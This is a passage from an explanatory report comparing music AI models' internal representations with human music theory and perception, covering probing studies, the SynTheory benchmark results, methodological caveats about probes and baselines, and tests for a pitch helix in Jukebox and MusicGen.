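# How the internal concepts of music AI models compare with human music theory and perception

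## What music theory describes, what a music model computes, and four ways they can match

A music model is a neural network trained mainly on music. Some music models generate music, for example by continuing a piano piece from its opening bars or turning a written request into a song. Others produce numerical descriptions of music that other software can use, for example to sort recordings by genre. Developers rarely teach these networks music theory. They set a prediction task, such as guessing the next note or filling in missing sound, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its guesses. Researchers have recently begun to check whether anything inside trained music models corresponds to the categories musicians use, such as notes, chords, keys and beats.

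Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) argue in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* that agreement between a model's concepts and human ones shows that familiar categories can arise from the statistics of music alone, while disagreement may expose patterns that theorists have missed. The comparison also has a practical motive, since someone who can locate the key inside a model may be able to change it there without retraining. But a model's concepts can "match" human ones in more than one sense. They can match music theory or what people hear, which are separate standards. Extracting the key from a network's internal numbers is also a much weaker finding than showing that the network relies on it.

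### Notes, chords and keys in C major

Pitch is how high or low a sound seems, and it depends mainly on how fast the sound vibrates. Middle C on a piano vibrates at about 262 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). The next C up vibrates twice as fast, at about 523 Hz. Musicians call the distance between the two an octave. They give both notes the same name because they treat them as versions of one note, a convention known as octave equivalence. All the Cs together make up one pitch class. Standard Western tuning divides the octave into twelve equal steps called semitones, each raising the frequency by about 6%, so there are twelve pitch classes.

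When a piano plays middle C, the string vibrates at 262 Hz and also at two, three, four and more times that frequency. These vibrations are called harmonics, and their relative strengths do much to give an instrument its timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note. Harmonics also make the sounds of certain notes overlap. The second harmonic of middle C coincides with the C an octave higher, and the third is within 1 Hz of a G. A model that places C close to its octave, or close to G, may therefore have learned only this overlap in the sound.

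An interval is the distance between two notes. E is four semitones above C, an interval called a major third, and G is seven semitones above C, a perfect fifth. Several notes together make a chord. Its root is the note it is built on, and its quality depends on the intervals above the root. C, E and G form the C major chord. Lowering the E by one semitone, to E flat, keeps the root at C but changes the quality from major to minor.

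A key consists of a central note, the tonic, and a scale that starts from it. The C major scale uses only the white keys of the piano. Theorists name each position in the scale and label the chords built on those positions with Roman numerals, using capitals for major chords and lower case for minor ones.

| Note | Frequency (Hz) | Semitones above C | Position in C major | Chord on that note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
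| C | 262 | 0 | tonic | C major (I) |
| D | 294 | 2 | supertonic | D minor (ii) |
| E | 330 | 4 | mediant | E minor (iii) |
| F | 349 | 5 | subdominant | F major (IV) |
| G | 392 | 7 | dominant | G major (V) |
| A | 440 | 9 | submediant | A minor (vi) |
| B | 494 | 11 | leading note | B diminished (vii°) |

A diminished chord stacks two intervals of three semitones each. The chords have different functions. *Harmonic Circuit* (Yu and Xia, 2026) describes the tonic (I) as the chord that listeners hear as stable, the dominant (V) as the one they hear as tense, and the step from V to I as the usual way to close a phrase. In C major, that step is a G chord followed by a C chord.

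A key has a tonic and a mode, which here means major or minor. The relative minor of C major is A minor, which uses the same seven notes but has A as its tonic. The parallel minor of C major is C minor, which keeps C as its tonic but lowers E, A and B by a semitone.

The circle of fifths puts all the keys in order. Going up from C seven semitones at a time gives G, D, A, E, B, F sharp, C sharp, A flat, E flat, B flat, F and then C again. Neighbouring major keys differ by one note. For example, G major has an F sharp where C major has an F. Each minor key shares a place with its relative major, which has the same notes, so C minor sits with E flat major, three steps from C major.

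In rhythm, the beat is the regular pulse people tap their feet to, and the tempo is its speed. Metre is the grouping of beats into bars, each with a strong first beat. A waltz has three beats per bar, and most pop songs have four. At 120 beats per minute, each beat lasts half a second, much longer than the slices audio models cut their input into.

### Theory and hearing

All these terms belong to music theory, a vocabulary that musicians developed to write, teach and analyse music, mostly Western music. Music perception is a separate subject that concerns what listeners hear. Psychologists measure this by asking people to rate how similar two sounds are, pick the higher of two notes, or tap along to a recording.

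The two can disagree. By shared notes, no key is closer to C major than A minor, and C minor is three steps away. Yet the university textbook *Fundamentals, Function, and Form* (Milne Publishing) says that parallel keys, such as C major and C minor, "sound quite similar" because they share a tonic and several other notes of the scale. This remark is not a listening experiment, but it is enough to show that the distance between C major and C minor depends on whether one counts notes or listens.

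Psychologists have found that some people can name a note without any reference, but only on certain instruments. Their ability to name notes depends partly on timbre, whereas in theory a C is a C on any instrument. Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, cite this finding as a warning that a network could also rely on timbre, and they played their test notes on 92 instruments to guard against it.

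### What goes into the models

Music models differ in their input and in how much music theory comes with it. Some, such as OpenAI's Jukebox (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020), work on recorded sound. A four-minute song at CD quality is a list of about 10 million numbers, which is very demanding to predict directly, so Jukebox compresses the sound first. One network replaces each short slice of audio with the nearest entry from a learned list of 2,048 codes, or tokens. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then learns to predict each token from those before it, and a decoder turns the predicted tokens back into sound. Jukebox learned from 1.2 million songs. The paper lists labels for these songs that include artist, album, genre, year and mood keywords, but no chords or keys.

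MusicGen, from Meta, works in much the same way. Copet, Kreuk and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*, trained it on 20,000 hours of licensed music. It represents audio as 50 slices a second with four tokens per slice, so one beat at 120 beats per minute, or half a second, takes up 25 slices. MusicGen also takes a written description of the music to produce. When the training data included tags such as key and tempo, Copet and colleagues added them to the description about a quarter of the time. Finding that MusicGen represents tempo or key is therefore weaker evidence that the model discovered them unaided than the same finding would be in a model that never received such words.

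Encoders such as MusicFM, MuQ and MERT turn recordings into useful numbers and do not generate music. They learn by filling in gaps, predicting which tokens belong in the hidden parts of a recording. Zhou, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Layer-wise Investigation of Large-Scale Self-Supervised Music Representation Models*, describe MusicFM and MuQ as having the same structure but producing their target tokens differently. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *MERT*, added a second target to emphasise pitch. It is a picture of the sound's frequencies in which every octave has the same number of bands, so some of the regularity of octaves was built into MERT by design. Gap-filling is still current practice, and the system in the *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) begins its training this way, with hidden spans of 0.4 seconds.

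Other models take symbols rather than sound as input. Aria reads piano music as a sequence of notes, each with its pitch, loudness, starting time and length. In *Scaling Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Symbolic Piano Performance*, Bradshaw, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained it to predict what comes next in about 60,000 hours of solo piano, which software had transcribed from recordings. They removed any labels for key, tempo and time signature, and marked no beats or bars. The symbols therefore give Aria the pitch of each note, but they don't show that two Cs in different octaves are related, and anything it learns about chords, keys or metre has to come from the notes. During training, Bradshaw and colleagues also shifted pieces up or down at random by up to five semitones, which exposed the network to the same patterns in many keys.

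Some models of written notes start with more information. The two that Yu and Xia studied, ChatMusician and MuPT, read a text notation whose opening lines state the metre and the key, so finding the key represented inside those models would not be surprising.

Audio-language models take in sound and a text question, and answer in text. *TinyMU* (2026) describes a typical design: an audio encoder turns the recording into numbers, a small network called a projector converts these into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. If such a system is asked which chord is playing and answers wrongly, it may still have the relevant information, so asking may not be enough without inspecting its internal numbers. In *Heard But Not Said*, Shin (2026) gave seven audio-language models two-second segments and asked whether each fitted a description, such as one in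 which only piano and bass are playing. The numerical scores that the models assigned to "yes" and "no" picked out the right moments more often than a fixed guess would. When Shin used the models' written yes or no instead, the success rate fell by about half.

### Layers, activations and four methods

Each of these networks is a stack of layers. For every moment of the input, a layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, adds its own contribution and passes on the resulting list, called the layer's activation. MuQ has 12 layers, and each produces 1,024 numbers for every slice of sound. At 25 slices a second, one second of music produces about 300,000 unlabeled numbers.

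How well a concept can be identified from a model depends a lot on which layer is tested. Zhou and colleagues tested each layer of MuQ separately and identified singers best from the first layer, pitch from the second, musical key from the fifth, genre from the sixth and song sections from the ninth. A concept that seems absent from a model may therefore be present in a layer that wasn't tested.

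A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as the key, from a model's activations. They run pieces with known keys through the model, train the probe on the activations from some of the pieces and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the test labels well, the activations contain enough information to work out the label.

It is less clear whether the model or the probe computed the concept, since a capable classifier can compute a good deal by itself. Wei and colleagues probed Jukebox and MusicGen with classifiers that had an intermediate layer of 512 units, which makes them more powerful than a simple weighted sum. A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. For musical key, Zhou and colleagues obtained a score of 66.9 from MuQ's activations and 15.0 from conventional measurements of the sound, so MuQ's training must account for some of the gap. For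 the sections of a song, the scores were 77.0 and 75.6. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the conventional measurements had an advantage there because their timing already matched that of the labels, but those scores alone don't show that MuQ contributed much.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to encode each activation as a few active entries from a very large dictionary and to reconstruct the activation from them. It needs no musical labels. Researchers call each entry a feature. To interpret a feature, they find the recordings that activate it most strongly and listen for what those recordings have in common.

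Singh and colleagues stress that a probe can find only the concepts researchers thought to look for, whereas an SAE can find patterns that theory has no name for. But a feature missing from an SAE is hard to interpret. The model may lack the concept, or the SAE, with its particular size and settings, may have divided the activations differently.

Activation patching starts from two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a phrase and the same phrase with one note changed. Researchers run the model on both, copy the activation at one layer from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If its output now resembles that of the second run, the copied activation contained something the output depends on.

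Steering means adding a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations while it generates music. The direction may come from a probe or an SAE feature. If adding a direction for "minor" makes the music minor, that direction influences the output.

Patching and steering test what a model uses, which a probe cannot, but they also need a control, because almost any large disturbance changes a network's output. Yu and Xia included one in a related experiment with ChatMusician and MuPT. They gave the models phrases that stopped just before the final tonic chord, and switched off the internal connections that seemed to matter most for predicting the chord's root. These made up fewer than 6% of all connections between different positions in the text. Both models lost most of their ability to predict the tonic, whereas switching off the same number of connections at random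 left the prediction almost unchanged.

### Four senses of "match"

These methods support different claims, which this report distinguishes with four terms. A concept is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the model's activations. It is a *distinct feature* if it has its own entry or direction in the activations and is not merely computable from others. It is *causally used* if altering its internal representation changes the model's output accordingly. A *perceptual match* is agreement between human listeners' judgements and either the model's responses or the distances between its activations. Labels from music theory are enough to test the first three, but testing for a perceptual match requires data from human listeners.

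A probe can sometimes decode a concept from a model's activations even though a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds no feature for it. Suppose a piano model's activations hold twelve running tallies, one for each pitch class, of how much that pitch class has sounded in the last few seconds, and nothing else about harmony. A probe will easily find the key by learning, for example, that many Fs and no F sharps favour C major over G major. An SAE trained on the same activations finds a feature for each of the twelve pitch classes but none for any key, because the key is not stored separately and has to be worked out from the tallies. Something like this may happen in real models. In *From Isolated feature to Orbits* (Lin and Xia, 2026), a probe could predict the tonic from MuQ's activations, though not very well, while the SAEs produced no feature for it.

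The invented model could also have a thirteenth number that is high when the music is in C major and low otherwise. C major would then be a distinct feature. But if the layers above chose each new note by copying figures from the previous bar and took no input from the thirteenth number, changing that number would not affect what the model plays. Training could produce such a model, because it rewards good predictions and would not necessarily remove a number that does no harm. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham, 2026) reports a milder case in Aria. Major and minor could be told apart from the model's activations with 82.1% accuracy, yet steering along the direction that separates them scattered the closing chords over many alternatives instead of turning them minor.

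In another version of the invented model, the thirteenth number does affect the output, and raising it in the middle of a piece in F sharp major changes the key to C major. The model now uses the concept causally. Every other key also has its own number, and the activations for two keys are similar to the extent that their scales share notes. C major is therefore very close to A minor and much farther from C minor. If listeners say that C minor sounds more like C major than A minor does, the model has a working concept of key but no perceptual match.

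The four terms are not levels that each require the one before. In the version with only twelve tallies, changing the tallies could well change the key of what the model plays next, so a concept can be causally used without being a distinct feature. Agreement with listeners can also occur without the relevant concept. Two notes an octave apart share many harmonics, so even a crude comparison of the raw sound, with no network, would rate them as similar.

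## Testing for notes, chords and tempo with trained classifiers

In *Codified audio language modeling learns useful representations for music information retrieval*, Castellon, Donahue and Liang (2021) ran an early test of what the activations of the music generator Jukebox contain. They fed labelled recordings to the model, averaged the activations of its middle layer over time, and trained probes to predict descriptive tags, genre, emotion and key. The test for key used electronic dance music and gave partial credit for near misses such as the relative minor. Probes on Jukebox's activations scored 66.7 out of 100, compared with 15.0 for answering "F minor" every time. Probes on three networks trained by other methods did no better than that constant answer. Two of those networks had learned to predict tags, none of which concern key.

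Key is therefore decodable from Jukebox. But chroma, a conventional measurement that adds up the sound's energy at each of the twelve pitch classes, scored 56.5 without any training on music. This also makes MuQ's score of 66.9 for key less impressive. Zhou and colleagues used the same collection, but their conventional measurements, which included chroma, scored no better than giving the same answer every time. Their baseline probe had probably learned nothing, and MuQ's real advantage is closer to ten points than fifty.

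A probe may predict a dance track's key partly from its bass line, drum pattern or singer. Wei and colleagues tried to remove these cues by making their own recordings, which they used for the first systematic test of music theory in music generators.

### Seven concepts, one at a time

Wei and colleagues wanted to test whether networks could recognise an interval or a chord by itself, because the context in a real song can reveal the answer. They also doubted the labels on real songs. In one published collection, 17,980 of 26,175 excerpts had needed their timing corrected. Their own dataset, SynTheory, has about 105,000 computer-generated clips in seven sets, all based on Western theory.

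| Concept | Possible answers | What else varies | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 12 pitch classes | 9 octaves, 92 instruments | 9,936 |
| Intervals | 12 sizes, from one semitone to an octave | 12 roots, 92 instruments, notes together, rising or falling | 39,744 |
| Scales | 7 types | 12 starting notes, 92 instruments, rising or falling | 15,456 |
| Chords | major, minor, diminished, augmented | 12 roots, 92 instruments, 3 inversions | 13,248 |
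| Chord progressions | 19 sequences of four chords | 12 keys, 92 instruments | 20,976 |
| Tempo | 50 to 210 beats per minute | 5 click sounds, 5 starting points | 4,025 |
| Time signatures | 8, such as 3/4 and 4/4 | 5 click sounds, 10 starting points, 3 levels of echo | 1,200 |

An augmented chord stacks two major thirds, and an inversion is a choice of which note is lowest. The seven scale types come from playing only the white keys of a piano, starting on a different one of the seven notes each time. Starting on C gives the major scale, and starting on D gives the Dorian scale. Musicians also call these scales modes, using the word more broadly than when it refers only to major and minor.

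### From clip to score

Wei and colleagues cut each clip to four seconds and ran it through Jukebox and three sizes of MusicGen, with no text description. In the largest MusicGen, each of the 48 layers produces 2,048 numbers for each of 200 slices of sound. The researchers averaged over the slices to get one list of 2,048 numbers per layer, then trained a separate probe for each concept on each layer. They trained the probes, which had 512 intermediate units each, on 70% of the clips and used the rest for validation and testing. For each concept, they reported the score from the best-performing layer.

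For comparison, they trained probes on three handcrafted measurements of the sound, both separately and together. These were chroma; the mel spectrogram, which records the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them; and a compressed description of the spectrum's overall shape, which reflects timbre. The scores in the table are the proportion of correct answers, except for tempo, which has a different measure, explained below.

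| Concept | Chance | Jukebox | MusicGen small | MusicGen medium | MusicGen large | Chroma alone | All handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.083 | 0.951 | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.866 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| Intervals | 0.083 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.972 | 0.820 | 0.997 |
| Scales | 0.143 | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.989 | 0.972 |
| Chords | 0.250 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
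| Progressions | 0.053 | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.901 | 0.869 | 0.868 |
| Tempo | – | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.965 | 0.847 | 0.947 |
| Time signatures | 0.125 | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.883 | 0.905 | 0.672 | 0.833 |
| Average | – | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.914 | 0.929 | 0.878 | 0.936 |

Probes decoded all seven concepts from both models far above chance. They scored higher on the smallest MusicGen model than on the two larger ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that the smallest model may encode music theory more efficiently. The probes themselves could also explain the difference, because their settings were identical even though they received twice as many input values from the large model as from the small one.

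### How much of this is already in the sound

The handcrafted measurements averaged 0.936, higher than the medium and large MusicGen models. On the notes task, chroma alone beat every MusicGen model and matched Jukebox, using a few dozen numbers per clip compared with 2,048 for the large MusicGen. When a single note is playing, chroma almost gives the answer directly, since the probe mostly has to find the largest of twelve totals. Wei and colleagues suspect that MusicGen did worse because isolated notes are rare in real music.

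The good score for handcrafted measurements means that a network could do well on most of SynTheory by preserving the sound in a usable form, without having formed any musical category. This isn't evidence against the claim that Jukebox and MusicGen encode these concepts. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Wei and colleagues tried many combinations of probe settings on the handcrafted measurements, whereas the models' probes had one fixed setting but a choice of 24 to 72 layers.

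Comparing two stages of MusicGen gives better evidence that the models contribute something. Probes scored only 0.383 on scales and 0.330 on progressions when applied to the codec, which compresses the audio before the transformer processes it. In the large model's transformer, they scored 0.905 and 0.901. The transformer must therefore convert the compressed audio into a form that makes scales and chords easier for a probe to extract. Jukebox's clearest advantages over the handcrafted measurements are in progressions, tempo and time signatures, all of which unfold over time.

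Wei and colleagues conclude that future benchmarks should test concepts that handcrafted measurements do not easily capture. They propose entangled tasks, such as identifying both the chord progression and the tempo in clips where both vary. These tasks would be harder to solve with simple measurements, but they would not show how much of the result is due to the probe itself.

### What the probe can work out for itself

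Chord quality shows the problem. Suppose a layer held only the twelve pitch-class tallies of the invented piano model. Every note belongs to three major chords and three minor ones. E, for example, is in C, E and A major and in C sharp, E and A minor. A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, would therefore give major and minor chords the same average score over the twelve roots, whatever its weights, so no threshold could separate all the major chords from all the minor ones. A probe with 512 intermediate units can separate them by using one unit to detect C, E and G together, another to detect C sharp, F and G sharp, and so on, and then labelling the detected chords major.

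Chroma consists of such tallies and has no entry for major or minor, yet Wei and colleagues' probe identified chord quality from it with 99.4% accuracy, so the probe must have combined the notes itself. The 99.7% accuracy for Jukebox could have the same explanation, so chord quality may be decodable from Jukebox without being a distinct feature in the model.

One check is to use a simpler probe. Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, tried linear probes on SynTheory with the large MusicGen. The average score fell from 0.929 to 0.685. Intervals fell from 0.972 to 0.618, and scales from 0.905 to 0.158, which is barely above chance. Tempo did not fall. Some of the loss may be due to poor fitting, since Zhao and colleagues left out logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, after it sometimes failed to converge.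 Still, Ma and Xia (2024), in *Exploring the Internal Mechanisms of Music LLMs*, also found that chord quality is hard to separate linearly in MusicGen's representations.

A network may store a concept in a non-linear form and use it, so accepting only linear probes would be too strict. Another check is to measure how much a given probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for language. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's activations, then trained them again after giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that a probe could only memorise. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with one intermediate layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task was much weaker evidence about the language model. Dropout, which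 is commonly used to limit memorisation by disabling random units during training, didn't help. Reducing the intermediate layer from 1,000 units to 10 did help, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

Wei and colleagues used a probe with 512 units and dropout, and reported no random-label control. A researcher could easily add one by assigning each of SynTheory's 144 combinations of root, quality and inversion at random to one of four classes. If the probe learned these classes as well as it learned major and minor, the 99% scores would be weak evidence that the music model represents chord quality.

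### What the split lets it memorise

The probe may have memorised individual chords. Each of the 144 chords occurs 92 times, once per instrument. For chords, Wei and colleagues give only the proportions of the training and test split, which suggests that they assigned clips at random. If so, the training set contained about 64 versions of every chord, and the test set contained the same chords on other instruments. A probe could then do well on the test by learning each chord separately, without learning what all minor chords have in common.

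The notes task has the same weakness. All nine Cs share one label, but a probe that learned each of the 108 pitches separately and attached a name to each would also do well, so a high score doesn't show that the model represents octave equivalence. Training the probe on some octaves and testing it on others would show whether the activations for different Cs have something in common. The equivalent test for chords would leave some roots out of training.

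Even a synthetic dataset can contain clues unrelated to the concept being tested. The progressions vi–IV–I–V in C major and i–VI–III–VII in A minor both consist of A minor, F major, C major and G major, in that order, but SynTheory labels them differently. A probe with access only to the chords would have to guess between the two labels, so its expected accuracy could not exceed 18 out of 19, or 94.7%. The probe trained on Jukebox scored 97.1%, so it must have used something besides the identity of the chords, most likely how high or low they are pitched in the clips.

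### Tempo and averaging over time

Wei and colleagues held out part of the range only for tempo. They trained the probe on the middle 70% of tempos, about 74 to 186 beats per minute, and tested it on slower and faster ones. The score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the true tempos.

R² tends to be high here because the test tempos form two groups far apart (50 to 73 and 187 to 210 beats per minute), which gives them a large variance of about 4,740. A probe that answered 74 for every slow clip and 186 for every fast one would have an average squared error of about 204, and so an R² of 1 − 204/4,740, or 0.957. The three MusicGen models scored between 0.956 and 0.969. Jukebox's 0.993 corresponds to a typical error of about 6 beats per minute, and the small MusicGen's 0.969 to about 12. Jukebox's activations therefore support fairly good estimates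 of unfamiliar tempos, while the MusicGen scores show little more than a distinction between slow and fast.

Averaging over time affects the other tasks more. Some scales, such as C major and D Dorian, have the same seven notes, but averaged chroma still scored 0.989 on the scale test while retaining little information about the order of notes. If each scale ends on its starting note an octave away, as scales usually do, that pitch class sounds twice and the others once, which is enough to identify the scale. Order matters more for chord progressions, because six of the ten major-key progressions contain the same four chords (I, IV, V and vi) in different orders. Jukebox scored about ten points higher than the handcrafted measurements on this task.

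That lead also needs to be interpreted with care, because a slice of a spectrogram describes only its own moment, while a transformer's activation at the same moment can also reflect everything earlier in the clip. An average of activations can therefore preserve the order of the chords even if the model has no notion of a progression. Zhao and colleagues also tried using only the last slice, in case the model had gathered all the information there. Their preferred probe, a non-linear one that repeatedly refits itself to the most informative directions, scored an average of 0.776 on the last slice and 0.942 on the mean over all slices, so the information is evidently spread across the clip. They acknowledge that the mean discards the order of the slices, so it can't show whether the activations change when the chord does.

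### Results on real recordings

Scores drop on real music. Zhao and colleagues repeated their probing with the large MusicGen on MusicBench, a collection of real recordings labelled with notes, keys and tempos. The probes scored 75.3% for notes and 67.5% for keys. For tempo, they did only slightly better than always guessing the average, with a squared error of 0.862 compared with about 1.

Whether models beat handcrafted measurements on harder tasks depends on the task and the measurement. In *Melody transcription via generative pre-training* (2022), Donahue, Thickstun and Liang trained a network to write down the melody of a song. With Jukebox's activations as input, it scored 0.744, against 0.631 with a mel spectrogram, and wrote far fewer notes outside the key. By contrast, *Chord Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025) reports an accuracy of 58.7% with MusicGen's activations, lower than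 with a constant-Q spectrogram, the octave-based picture of the sound that MERT learned to predict. It also notes that the melody study compared Jukebox only with mel spectrograms, which are a weaker basis for recognising chords.

These two experiments show why the choice of baseline matters as much on real music as on SynTheory. They used different models, so they don't settle whether melody is better represented than harmony.

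### Which layers carry which attributes

Castellon and colleagues used Jukebox's middle layer because probes did best there on average. Wei and colleagues later found that probe scores on SynTheory generally rose with depth and dipped slightly near the end. In the larger MusicGen models, scores first fell steeply in the early layers, while the small model's scores stayed high throughout.

Later studies found that different attributes were easiest to detect in different layers. Zhou and colleagues found the same order in MuQ and MusicFM. In MusicFM, the first layer was best for detecting singer and pitch, the third for key, the fifth for genre and the sixth for singing technique. They describe this as a shift from acoustic to semantic information. In both models, the activations also became steadily less similar to the input with each layer. The last layer was not the best for any task, and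 one well-chosen layer usually beat a learned mixture of all the layers.

Kanatas, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Layer?*, extended the comparison to 12 models and 15 tasks. They found that the order in which musical attributes peak across the layers depends on how a model was trained. In models trained to fill in gaps, such as MERT, MusicFM and MuQ, probes for pitch, key and chords worked best about 30% of the way through the layers. Probes for genre, emotion and similar attributes peaked at 53%, and those for beats at 64%. In models trained to predict what comes next, including MusicGen, probes for most attributes worked best in the middle layers, but those for pitch, key and chords peaked closer to the deepest layers, plausibly because predicting the next sound requires pitch information at the output. Kanatas and colleagues call these orderings coarse and fragile, and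 the orderings cannot be used to predict the best layer for a particular model and task.

Findings on MERT conflict somewhat. In *Do Music LLMs Learn Symbolic Concepts?*, Ma, Li and Xia (2024) found that pitch and chord root became stronger in the deeper layers of both MERT and MusicGen. The MusicGen result fits the later study, but the MERT result is hard to reconcile with a peak at 30%. They also found that both models retained pitch better than timbre, and chord root better than chord quality.

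Differences between probes could explain part of such conflicts. In Hewitt and Liang's language experiments, probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but they could also memorise random labels more easily on the first layer. Taking this into account changed the ranking of the layers. Kanatas and colleagues cite that work as a reason for caution, and their own probes had 512 intermediate units.

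They also devised a test of pitch structure that needs no key or chord labels. They shifted each recording up or down by a known number of semitones and trained a linear probe so that its outputs for the two versions differed by the corresponding rotation around the circle of fifths. Across layers, performance on this test correlated with that of ordinary probes, on average at 0.87 for pitch, 0.83 for key and about 0.6 for chords. Because the circle was built into the probe, its success does not mean that the models arrange keys in a circle. But the test does examine how activations change when the same music moves to another key, which SynTheory does not do because it labels each clip separately.

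## Whether models arrange pitch in a spiral, as psychologists do

A probe can name notes correctly even if the model doesn't treat Cs in different octaves as related. A more direct test is to compare the model's activations for different notes. If the model has something like octave equivalence, its activations should return part of the way to where they started each time the notes climb an octave. Psychologists describe human pitch similarly, as a spiral that makes one turn per octave.

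### The pitch helix and the evidence for it

The pitch helix represents pitch as a spiral shaped like a coiled spring. Each semitone is a step up and a step round, and the spiral completes one turn per octave, so every C lies directly above the previous C. Height represents how high the note sounds, and angle represents its pitch class, which psychologists also call chroma. Shepard (1982), in *Geometrical approximations to the structure of musical pitch*, argued that a straight line from low to high can explain why neighbouring notes sound similar, but not why notes at certain intervals also seem closely related when people hear them as music. The helix allows for both. An article in Acoustics Today (2010) traces the idea of the helix back at least to Drobisch in the mid-nineteenth century.

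If the helix is right, notes exactly an octave apart should sound more alike than notes slightly more or less than an octave apart. Jacoby, Undurraga and colleagues (2019), in *Universal and Non-universal Features of Musical Pitch Perception Revealed by Singing*, tested this by playing US listeners pairs of melodies. In the second melody, the last two notes had moved down by 10, 12 or 14 semitones. Musicians rated the 12-semitone version as clearly more similar to the original than the other two, and non-musicians did too, but by a smaller margin.

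In their main experiment, they asked 38 US musicians, 41 US non-musicians and 43 Tsimane' to sing back pairs of tones. The Tsimane' are a people of the Bolivian Amazon who live in relative isolation from Western music. Many of the tones lay far outside anyone's singing range, so the participants had to choose which notes to sing. All three groups roughly preserved the interval between the two tones. The US participants also tended to sing the same pitch classes they had heard, musicians much more than non-musicians. The Tsimane' did not do this more often than chance.

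Jacoby and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the missing octave effect. The result was the same for the most accurate half of the Tsimane', who sang intervals about as well as the US non-musicians, and for tones with harmonics. Spoken feedback that coached participants to match the pitch class made little difference. However, the Tsimane' rarely matched the exact pitch even when they could easily sing the tone, so the missing octave effect may be part of a more general indifference to exact pitch when copying a melody.

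Other findings point towards a universal basis. Grasse and Tata (2026), in *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music*, cite experiments in which three-month-old infants were sensitive to pitch class. McPherson, Dolan and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations*, studied how notes played together fuse into one sound, which is a different ability from recognising the same note in another octave. On current evidence, a music model with a pitch helix would resemble US listeners, especially musicians, but not necessarily people in general.

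### Fitting a spiral to 36 notes

Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, looked for a helix in Jukebox and the largest MusicGen. They took 36 isolated notes from SynTheory for each of the 92 instruments, one per semitone from the C below middle C upwards. Like Wei and colleagues, they averaged each layer's activations over time, which gave one list of up to 4,800 numbers for each note at each layer.

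To reduce these lists to something they could compare with a spiral, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the lists differ most. They kept the top five directions and tried all ten ways of choosing three of them. Each choice turns the 36 notes into 36 points in three-dimensional space. They then adjusted the following spiral to pass as close to the points as possible:

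y(p) = h(p)·c + r(p)·[cos θ(p)·u + sin θ(p)·v]

h(p) = h_pitch·p + h₀

r(p) = r_slope·p + r₀

θ(p) = ω·(p − p₀)

Here p is the number of the note, from 1 to 36, and y(p) is the point the formula predicts for it. The direction c is the spiral's axis. The spiral turns in the plane of the directions u and v, which are at right angles to c and to each other. The height h starts from h₀ and increases by h_pitch with each semitone. The radius r starts from r₀ and can grow or shrink according to r_slope, which makes the spiral conical. The angle θ advances by ω per semitone, and p₀ sets where the turning begins. In Shepard's helix, ω is 30 degrees, so twelve semitones make one full turn.

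The score, Helicality, is 1 divided by the average squared distance between the real and predicted points, so a closer fit scores higher. For each instrument, Yagi and colleagues used the best score across the ten projections and all layers. Jukebox averaged 2.28 over the 92 instruments and MusicGen averaged 1.16, compared with 0.371 for random points. Jukebox's scores ranged from 0.812 for the ocarina, a small flute-like instrument, to 9.410 for the Hammond organ.

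In a longer report on Jukebox, published in Japanese as *音楽基盤モデルにおける音響特徴と内在音高螺旋の関係*, the same group (八木, 高道 and colleagues, 2026) describes standardising the points before fitting the spiral. Knowing this makes the scores easier to interpret. If each of the three axes has a variance of 1, the total variance is 3, and a score can be converted into the share of that variance the spiral explains. A score of 2.28, for example, means an average squared error of 1/2.28, or 0.44, so the spiral explains 85% of the variance.

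| Points | Helicality | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Random points, average | 0.371 | 10% |
| Pure tone in Jukebox | 0.619 | 46% |
| Ocarina in Jukebox | 0.812 | 59% |
| Average instrument in MusicGen | 1.16 | 71% |
| Average instrument in Jukebox | 2.28 | 85% |
| Best synthetic tone in Jukebox | 7.744 | 96% |
| Hammond organ in Jukebox | 9.410 | 96% |

The fit is therefore close for the average instrument in Jukebox and looser in MusicGen. Instruments that scored high in one model also tended to score high in the other (correlation 0.59), so the sounds themselves seem to affect how clear the spiral is.

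### Which harmonics produce the spiral

Yagi and colleagues built 137 types of synthetic tone. Each contained a fundamental frequency and a selection from its second to eighth harmonics and from components at a half, a third and a quarter of the fundamental. In some tones all components were equally strong, and in others they weakened with distance from the fundamental. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each component raised or lowered Helicality.

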